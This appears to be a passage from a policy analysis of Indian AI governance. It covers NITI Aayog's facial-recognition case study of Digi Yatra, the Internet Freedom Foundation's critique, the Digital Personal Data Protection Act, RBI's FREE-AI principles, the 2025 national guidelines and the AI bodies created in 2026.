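The Ministry of Civil Aviation published the Digi Yatra policy in 2018. It first planned a central identity platform, then switched to a distributed design that keeps the passenger's credential on the passenger's own phone. The Digi Yatra Foundation, a non-profit company established in 2019, runs the scheme. NITI Aayog based its account on the March 2021 version of the policy, which works as follows:

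1. The passenger enrols in an app and proves their identity, for example with Aadhaar, the national biometric identity system. The app creates an encrypted identity wallet on the phone.
2. The passenger shares identity and travel credentials with the airport, which can use a blockchain-based ledger to check that they are genuine.
3. An officer of the Central Industrial Security Force, which guards Indian airports, carries out the first authentication.
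4. At later checkpoints, such as security and boarding, cameras verify the passenger's face.
5. The airport deletes the face data from its local database 24 hours after the flight departs.

Passengers who don't enrol, or whose faces the system fails to recognise, show their documents to staff as before.

Keeping credentials on phones avoids a central database from which a hacker could steal them all, but it does not control what happens to the copy the airport receives. The policy lets the operator change the deletion settings "based on security requirements" and share passenger data with any security agency or other government agency under the protocols in force at the time. It also lets passengers consent to sharing data with businesses such as taxi companies.

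NITI Aayog had a stake in the scheme it was assessing. In 2021 the foundation asked it to find a start-up to build the new system. NITI Aayog set up an expert committee to identify risks and guide a proof of concept, then ran a developer competition with the foundation, the government's Atal Innovation Mission and Amazon Web Services. The draft discloses this history, but its findings would have carried more weight coming from an outside evaluator.

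### The findings under each principle

| Principle | Safeguards NITI Aayog found | Main recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and reliability | Face readers must meet an international image standard. | Name an agency to publish standards on bias, errors and explainability. Collect passengers' feedback. |
| Equality | The policy has special procedures for older and disabled passengers, and a manual alternative. | Get explicit consent from every adult, not from the "head of the family". |
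| Inclusivity and non-discrimination | Developers tested their software on 11,157 images of 1,000 people, many in disguise. | Set standards for bias and for representative data. Keep the manual option. Give notices in English and at least one local language. |
| Privacy and security | Credentials stay on the phone, and airports delete travel data after 24 hours. | Set a retention period for each type of data. Define the security exceptions. Share data with businesses only if the passenger opts in. |
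| Transparency | "Independent teams" and government agencies can audit the system. | Specify who the auditors are and allow non-governmental audits. State how likely errors are and what staff should do about them. |
| Accountability | A planned complaints system covers airlines and travel agencies. | Create a full complaints process with a right of appeal. Monitor performance. Bind outside vendors by contract. |
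| Positive human values | None listed. | Let passengers withdraw consent or delete their data if new uses emerge. Make sharing with government agencies comply with *Puttaswamy*. |

The exercise improved two of the principles. Part 1 had worded the privacy principle to cover only training data, but NITI Aayog now applied it to the personal data of anyone in the system. The seventh principle had been a vague duty not to disturb social harmony. The draft made it about profiling and uses of AI that violate fundamental rights, which are easier for an auditor to check.

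The recommendation on family consent shows the value of studying a real scheme, because Part 1 discussed fairness at length without anticipating that one relative might hand over another's face data. The recommendations on deletion and sharing address the widest exceptions in the policy. NITI Aayog suggested that an ethics committee define these exceptions, but did not recommend removing the power to extend retention.

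The weakest finding is on accuracy. NITI Aayog lists the test images as a safeguard, but does not report how often the chosen system failed or whether it failed more often for women. In its introduction, it argues that greater efficiency alone should not justify FRT, but it does not address whether Digi Yatra offers more than that. The benefits it lists are shorter queues, less paperwork, lower costs and less physical contact. Only the last, which it links to Covid-19, is clearly more than a gain in efficiency.

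For other FRT systems, the draft goes further than Part 2. Public bodies would set up autonomous ethics committees to draft standards, oversee each system and publish annual reports. Before buying a system, an agency would assess the risks and show why it needed AI. It would publish error rates for different groups and let non-governmental bodies monitor performance. Developers would need their own ethics committees, outside audits and a way for humans to take over uncertain cases. People with complaints could go to an ombudsman, and serious cases could go to a constitutional court.

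All of this would depend on a data protection law, which NITI Aayog wanted "at the earliest". The government had withdrawn its previous bill that year. The new law was to create a regulator, provide for penalties and remedies, protect biometric data, and apply to state agencies, including the police.

### Whether Digi Yatra was too easy a case

The Internet Freedom Foundation sent NITI Aayog a response drafted with Anupam Guha of the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, which Jain summarises in *Read our response to the Niti Aayog's draft discussion paper*. The foundation argued mainly that police use is the most harmful use of FRT and that NITI Aayog had failed to deal with it properly. The foundation had counted at least 29 police projects, besides a planned national system. It asked for a complete ban on police use of FRT and on emotion recognition, which tries to infer feelings from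 faces.

The draft does address policing. NITI Aayog warns that errors in security systems may lead to "gross violations of a person's right to life and liberty", and describes how payments for flagging suspects could encourage excessive surveillance. The draft's annex lists 17 Indian systems, ten of which serve law enforcement or involve a police force. One of them, in Surat, has compared live video with a watchlist since 2015.

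But NITI Aayog did not give any of these ten systems the principle-by-principle review it gave Digi Yatra. Choosing Digi Yatra also made the principles look easier to apply than they are. Its main safeguards are consent, a manual alternative and a credential on the passenger's own phone, none of which a police camera can offer. According to the introduction, FRT should always be voluntary, which taken literally would rule out nearly all police surveillance. But the draft later exempts some urgent surveillance from its transparency rule during a security threat or a law-and-order problem. The charge is therefore largely right, even though NITI Aayog recognises the danger in the draft.

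The case for a total ban is less convincing. Jain argues that Indian policing is so flawed that no safeguards would be enough, and that wrongful arrests do irreversible damage. But a ban would also stop limited searches that might pass the *Puttaswamy* test, such as matching a rescued child's photograph to a missing-person report. NITI Aayog could have considered a moratorium on police use until Parliament passed a law. Its annex describes such a proposal from the Australian Human Rights Commission, along with bans in several American cities, but its recommendations address neither.

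Several of the foundation's other objections concern how FRT works in practice. Jain points out that an explanation of which facial features produced a match is of little use to an officer who has arrested the wrong person. She also argues that purpose creep affects systems as well as data, because a system built for one setting can spread to others as people get used to it. NITI Aayog's safeguards mostly concern data and would not prevent this spread.

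Jain also stresses that machine learning systems are probabilistic and will always make some errors. NITI Aayog had proposed that a system give no answer when its confidence is too low. This would prevent some false matches but send more genuine passengers to the manual lane.

Jain calculates that a 2 percent error rate in Digi Yatra would affect 1,886 people a day at Bengaluru airport, which handled 94,330 travellers on 21 October 2022. That is the upper limit for that error rate because it assumes every traveller uses the scheme. If one in ten did, the figure would be about 190. Her point about transparency is stronger. NITI Aayog praised the Digi Yatra policy for disclosing how the scheme works, but Jain could not find the version NITI Aayog cited, 7.5, in any official source and had to use version 5.2, from 2018.

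### The later versions

The paper changed status after the consultation. The Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy's *Responsible AI for All* (2023), a white paper dated June, carries a disclaimer that NITI Aayog funded the work but that responsibility for its findings and opinions "completely rests" with Vidhi. The Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy's *Responsible AI for All* (2024), a research paper that NITI Aayog published in April, repeats the disclaimer. Its introduction still describes it as the third paper in NITI Aayog's series, but a ministry could reasonably treat it as a think tank's research rather than government advice.

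Some changes made the text milder towards the state. The revised text replaced the detailed call for a data protection law that binds the police with a single sentence on MeitY's ongoing work on a framework. It dropped a passage on how heavily Indian cities use surveillance cameras and a remark that cameras can capture faces covertly. It also dropped the annex's section on people who never joined a scheme, although a table still covers the risk. Where the draft said the government "must" identify an agency to set standards for Digi Yatra, the revised text says it "may" do so.

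Other changes strengthened the paper. The Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy extended most of the recommendations to private companies, called for rules on who is liable for harm, and said victims may need compensation. It also called for independent audits and ethics committees to back up explanations of how a system works, which partly answers Jain's criticism. It did not add a ban on police use.

The 2024 version was out of date when it appeared. It describes Digi Yatra as running at only three airports (Delhi, Varanasi and Bengaluru), but the scheme had reached more than a dozen by the end of 2023. It also refers to a "prospective" data protection law, eight months after Parliament passed one. It acknowledges that nobody had yet assessed in depth whether Digi Yatra improved service.

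### The data protection law

The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, passed in August 2023, implements some of the 2022 draft's recommendations. It requires specific consent through a clear affirmative action, so the head of a family cannot consent for a spouse. People can withdraw consent and ask for their data to be erased. A Data Protection Board can impose penalties.

The act falls short on two points that matter especially for FRT. Unlike the 2011 rules, it has no stricter category for biometric data. It also lets the central government exempt state agencies on grounds such as security and public order, and relaxes most duties when the purpose is to investigate crime. Jain had warned about the power to exempt agencies when it appeared in the 2022 bill, noting that it could cover Digi Yatra data.

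The government issued rules under the act in November 2025 and gave organisations 18 months, until May 2027, to comply with the main duties. Digi Yatra was therefore still under the 2011 rules in late 2026. Even after May 2027, the act would not govern what an exempt agency did with a passenger's face data obtained from an airport. The passenger could still rely on *Puttaswamy*, but would have to discover the transfer and go to court.

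## What later Indian AI policy kept and dropped (2021 to 2026)

MeitY and the sector regulators wrote most of India's AI policy after 2021. Four kinds of evidence could show that NITI Aayog's papers influenced them: citations, shared ideas, shared people, and new institutions like those the papers proposed. Shared ideas are the weakest evidence because nearly every set of AI principles includes fairness, transparency and accountability. An Indian committee could have taken these from the OECD's 2019 principles, which many governments have used as a model.

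### Finance, health and telecoms

The Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the central bank, cited the papers directly in its *FREE-AI Committee Report* (August 2025), named for the Framework for Responsible and Ethical Enablement of Artificial Intelligence. The RBI had announced the committee, which studied AI in finance, in December 2024. The report's chapter on Indian policy mentions the 2021 principles and links to Part 1, but only as background. The committee then presents seven principles of its own, called sutras after the Sanskrit word for "thread", and does not credit NITI Aayog with any of them. NIPFP, a research institute under the finance ministry, mapped the two sets of principles onto each other and called for a more cohesive national framework.

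The committee's survey suggests that few financial firms had adopted the record-keeping, audits and bias checks recommended in Part 1. RBI surveyed 612 banks and other institutions in early 2025 and found 127 using or developing AI. Of those, 18 percent kept audit logs, 15 percent used tools that help explain a model's output, and 14 percent audited regularly. About a third checked for bias, but only during development. Finance has one of India's strongest regulators, so sectors with weaker regulators had probably not done better.

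In health and telecoms, the only link to Part 1 is shared ideas. The Indian Council of Medical Research has ethical guidelines on AI that call for bias audits, independent ethics review and a clear division of responsibility between developers and healthcare providers. The Telecommunication Engineering Centre, which sets technical standards, has a voluntary standard for rating the fairness of AI systems. Both appear in Ravindran, Singh, Ghosh and colleagues' *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), the national framework that MeitY released that November. The shared ideas may not have come from Part 1, since medicine had ethics committees long before AI and researchers all over the world work on fairness testing.

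### The January 2025 report

The government returned to general principles in November 2023, when a subcommittee on AI governance began work under an advisory group led by the Principal Scientific Adviser. MeitY published the subcommittee's report on 6 January 2025, took comments until 27 February, and received more than 2,500 submissions.

The report proposed eight principles (Independent Directors Databank, 2025): transparency; accountability; safety, reliability and robustness; privacy and security; fairness and non-discrimination; human-centred values and "do no harm"; inclusive and sustainable innovation; and digital-by-design governance, which means building rules into technology. Five closely resemble principles from 2021.

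Accounts of the principles' origin differ slightly. According to the Internet Governance Project's *India's Report on AI Governance Guidelines Development* (2025), the subcommittee wanted its principles to match those of the OECD, NITI Aayog and the industry association NASSCOM. Tech Policy Press' *India's AI Governance Guidelines Report* traces them to the OECD and Indian industry bodies and does not mention NITI Aayog. The wording suggests a mixture, since "privacy and security" is NITI Aayog's name for the principle, while "human-centred values" and "robustness" are OECD terms. NITI Aayog was therefore one source among several, and probably not the main one. The phrase "do no harm" also reappeared, although Mohandas and colleagues had asked NITI Aayog in 2020 to replace that standard with one based on rights.

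The Internet Governance Project saw little value in general principles not tied to evidence about particular uses. It argued that a medical AI system should face the same kind of review as a drug, and that existing law already covers discrimination by software if someone can prove it. But such discrimination is often hard to prove. A rejected job applicant usually can't see how the software scored other people, so existing law may be of little use without a duty of transparency.

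### Why the principles changed again

MeitY appointed a new committee in July 2025 to review the comments and draft the final guidelines. The committee dropped the eight principles and adapted RBI's seven sutras. Rahul Matthan, a technology lawyer who served on both this committee and RBI's, wrote in a Mint column, *India's guidelines on AI governance will aid innovation*, that the members agreed unanimously to use RBI's principles and modified them slightly to suit other sectors and national priorities. He welcomed their "pro-innovation tilt".

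Overlapping membership helps to explain why the national guidelines adopted the RBI committee's principles. Four of the eight people on the committee, which had recently written the principles, also helped to write the guidelines: Matthan, Balaraman Ravindran of the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, Debjani Ghosh of NITI Aayog, and Abhishek Singh of MeitY.

The same list includes three people with ties to NITI Aayog. Ravindran, who chaired the drafting committee, had contributed to both 2021 papers. Ghosh, a former president of NASSCOM, was a distinguished fellow at NITI Aayog, and Amlan Mohanty was a non-resident fellow there. Ravindran and Ghosh had also served on the subcommittee behind the January report. The committee therefore knew about NITI Aayog's principles when it chose different ones.

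A press report reposted by LexisNexis, *India's new AI governance guidelines push hands-off approach* (2025), put the change more strongly, saying the final text "strips away much of the previous work" by NITI Aayog and the OECD that the January draft had relied on. This is accurate for the principles and their sources. Ravindran and colleagues cite neither 2021 paper, and their example of responsible AI principles that organisations can adopt voluntarily is NASSCOM's handbook for developers. They keep the slogan "AI for All", but the preface credits it to the prime minister.

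The press report is less accurate about the rest of the document. The committee still uses the OECD's definition of an AI incident, and it cites a different NITI Aayog paper, from August 2020, on the Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture. The architecture, first used in finance, is a system for sharing personal data through digital consent tokens. The committee suggests adapting it so that developers can train models on personal data while protecting privacy and leaving a record for auditors. It acknowledges that privacy tools can make a model perform worse, and that consent at the training stage does little to control how people later use the model. NITI Aayog's work on data infrastructure thus influenced the guidelines more visibly than its work on ethics did.

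Later policy also kept the institutional proposals. The January report had already suggested a coordinating group of ministries, a technical secretariat and a database of AI incidents. The law firm AZB & Partners, in *MeitY releases Guidelines on AI Governance* (2025), therefore read the final guidelines as putting the January report into practice.

In Lokmat Times' *India's AI guidelines favour coordination over control*, the industry body NASSCOM said the guidelines put into effect the innovation-centred model it had consistently proposed. The claim was reasonable, since the January report drew on NASSCOM's principles and the final guidelines cite its handbook.

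### The two sets of principles

| 2021 principle | Nearest 2025 sutra | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and reliability | Safety, Resilience and Sustainability | Adds early warnings and energy efficiency. Omits compensation. |
| Equality | Fairness and Equity | Merges with the next principle. |
| Inclusivity and non-discrimination | Fairness and Equity | Mentions marginalised communities, but does not list religion, caste or sex. Omits redress. |
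| Privacy and security | None for privacy | Safety, Resilience and Sustainability covers security. |
| Transparency | Understandable by Design | Requires explanations for users and regulators. Omits outside audit. |
| Accountability | Accountability | Divides responsibility by function, risk and due diligence. Omits impact assessment. |
| Positive human values | People First, in part | Adds human oversight. Omits social harmony. |
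| None | Trust is the Foundation | Turns one of NITI Aayog's reasons for having principles into a principle. |
| None | Innovation over Restraint | New. |

Some omissions matter less than the table suggests, because Ravindran and colleagues cover those subjects elsewhere. They recommend complaint procedures in several languages, voluntary audits, and impact assessments as part of companies' transparency reports.

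Later policy improves on the 2021 principles in a few ways. None of NITI Aayog's seven principles required human oversight, while People First gives humans final control "as far as possible". The new sutra on explanations calls for them to the extent "technically feasible", a narrower exception than Part 1's "to the extent possible". The proposed incident database, to which organisations could report failures without fear of penalties, resembles one that Kakkar and Singh had requested but NITI Aayog had not included in its papers.

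RBI's version made accountability clearer, but the later national version made it less clear. RBI made the institution that deploys a system fully responsible for its decisions, so a borrower whom a model wrongly rejects knows to complain to the lender. Ravindran and colleagues would divide responsibility among developers, deployers and others, and leave the details to a future liability scheme. Dividing it is reasonable, because a small clinic that uses a large company's model cannot inspect it and perhaps should not bear all the blame. But someone harmed by a system still doesn't know who should pay, which was also the main gap in Part 1.

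### Emphasis or substance

The approach to regulation changed mainly in emphasis. The 2025 guidelines keep Part 2's preference for light rules, voluntary measures, sandboxes and enforcement by sector regulators. Neither document has a scale of risk, and Ravindran and colleagues list an Indian framework for classifying risks as something to develop.

Innovation over Restraint matters in close cases, because it puts responsible innovation before caution "all other things being equal". Suppose an education department wants software to predict which pupils will drop out, and nobody knows how often it is wrong or whether the label will harm a child. Under Part 2, a regulator could try it in a few schools under supervision and then decide on rules. The 2025 guidelines also allow such a trial, but if the regulator wanted to require approval before schools used the software, it would have to explain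 why. The committee advises regulators to avoid compulsory approvals and licences unless they are necessary, and to give priority to "real and present harm". This advice favours the department, because evidence of harm is scarcest when a system is new.

Public procurement also lost much of its importance. Part 2 proposed that the government require responsible practices from anyone selling it AI. The 2025 committee wants officials trained to manage procurement, but does not propose conditions for suppliers. Its incentives for voluntary compliance include certification, access to sandboxes and technical help.

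The larger change concerns rights. NITI Aayog had based its principles on the Constitution, whereas Ravindran and colleagues mention constitutional provisions only when listing the kinds of law they reviewed. Their People First sutra says AI should "reflect the value systems of the people" it serves. Those values may be the majority's. Part 1 had placed constitutional morality above the majority's values, but the guidelines have no counterpart to it. The Constitution still applies to the state, but the guidelines give officials no reason to consider it.

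An annex to the guidelines matches seven harms with the laws that apply to them, which partly addresses SFLC.in's complaint in 2020 that citizens could not tell which law protected them. For discrimination by recruitment software, it lists laws on disability, transgender people, wages, and atrocities against Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes. The annex does not cover people who are wrongly refused a welfare benefit by a government system, a central risk in Part 1.

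Dropping the separate privacy principle is a modest change of substance compared with the major loss of the constitutional foundation. India had no general data protection law in 2021, so a privacy principle filled a gap. Parliament has since passed the Digital Personal Data Protection Act, and a principle that merely repeated it would add little. But the act's main duties are not yet in force, and state agencies may be exempt from them. Ravindran and colleagues also ask whether limits on collecting and reusing data are compatible with modern AI, and how far the act's exemptions should allow training on publicly available personal data. People who want to keep those limits could have cited a separate privacy principle.

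### The new institutions

The 2021 proposal for a Council for Ethics and Technology (CET) has no direct successor. The 2025 committee divided similar work among an AI Governance Group, a Technology and Policy Expert Committee (TPEC) to advise it, and the recently established AI Safety Institute. In April 2026 the government created TPEC and the governance group, which it named the AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG). IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* calls AIGEG India's first formal high-level body for coordinating AI policy across ministries.

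| Body | Members | Independence | Role | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CET | Experts in computing, law, social science and other fields, with civil society and industry | Independent, according to Part 2 | Advise ministries and regulators | Proposed in 2021, not created |
| AIGEG | Ten ministers, senior officials and government representatives | Part of government | Coordinate policy across ministries and regulators | Created in April 2026 |
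| TPEC | MeitY's secretary, two academics and three industry bodies | Chaired by MeitY | Advise the AIGEG | Created in April 2026 |
| AI Safety Institute | A central hub with research institutions and private partners | Part of the government's IndiaAI Mission | Research, testing and draft standards | Set up in 2025 |

The AIGEG has the political authority that the CET would have lacked. The IT minister chairs it, and its members include the Principal Scientific Adviser, the Chief Economic Adviser and NITI Aayog's chief executive, according to MeitY. It can settle disagreements between ministries, which an outside council could not. But it isn't independent, and its final membership ties it more closely to MeitY than the 2025 committee had proposed. The committee suggested the Principal Scientific Adviser as chair, with seats for RBI, the competition authority, the Data Protection Board and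 other regulators. The AIGEG has no regulators as members, although its job includes coordinating them.

The expert committee also differs from the plan. Ravindran and colleagues had wanted experts in law, public policy, public administration and national security as well as engineering. MeitY (2026) instead appointed Ravindran, Rajat Moona of the Indian Institute of Technology Gandhinagar, and representatives of NASSCOM, the Data Security Council of India and the hardware association MAIT. No seat is reserved for a lawyer, a social scientist or a civil society representative, all of whom Part 2 had wanted on the CET. MeitY's secretary chairs the committee and convenes the group it advises, so the experts are unlikely to challenge the ministry publicly. MeitY is responsible for both promoting AI and guiding its regulation, which makes outside criticism more valuable.

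The AIGEG may give more attention to jobs, which none of the 2021 principles covered. MeitY's order for the AIGEG mentions transition plans that account for informality, differences in skills and regional variation. IndiaAI's *Government of India constitutes AI Governance and Economic Group* lists both the guidelines and the Economic Survey, the finance ministry's annual review, among the reasons for creating the group.

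The April announcements describe the two bodies' duties but no decisions. Rediff's *India Forms AI Governance Body Led by Ashwini Vaishnaw* reports that the AIGEG will coordinate policy and oversee issues that affect several sectors, and News On AIR's *Govt constitutes technology and policy expert committee to support functioning of AIGEG* (2026) describes the TPEC as a source of expert advice. The AI Safety Institute began earlier, and RBI reported in August 2025 that the institute's partners were taking up projects under the IndiaAI Mission's safety programme. The institute cannot order a company to change or withdraw a system. Enforcement remains with ministries and sector regulators, as under Part 2.

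### The first binding rules

The guidelines are voluntary, and MeitY's secretary, S. Krishnan, said at their release that the government had no immediate plans for an AI law. The government issued its first binding rules aimed specifically at AI under existing legislation on online platforms. MeitY proposed compulsory labels for AI-generated content in October 2025 and amended its rules for platforms in early 2026. According to PIB's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), a government explainer from February, the amended rules provide complaint procedures and faster removal of harmful AI-generated content.

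There is little sign that these rules came from the 2021 papers. Labels are a form of transparency, but they address deepfakes, whereas NITI Aayog was mainly concerned with automated decisions about loans, jobs or benefits. PIB places the rules within the existing law on platforms. It credits NITI Aayog with developing the national AI strategy, but its account of India's AI institutions does not mention the 2021 principles.

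The rules also came before the advice that was supposed to inform them. Ravindran and colleagues had recommended that the new governance group and its experts review the law on deepfakes and suggest any further measures. AZB & Partners thought companies would benefit if the government waited for expert recommendations on technical standards before completing the rules. MeitY had the amended rules in place by mid-February, two months before it appointed the TPEC.
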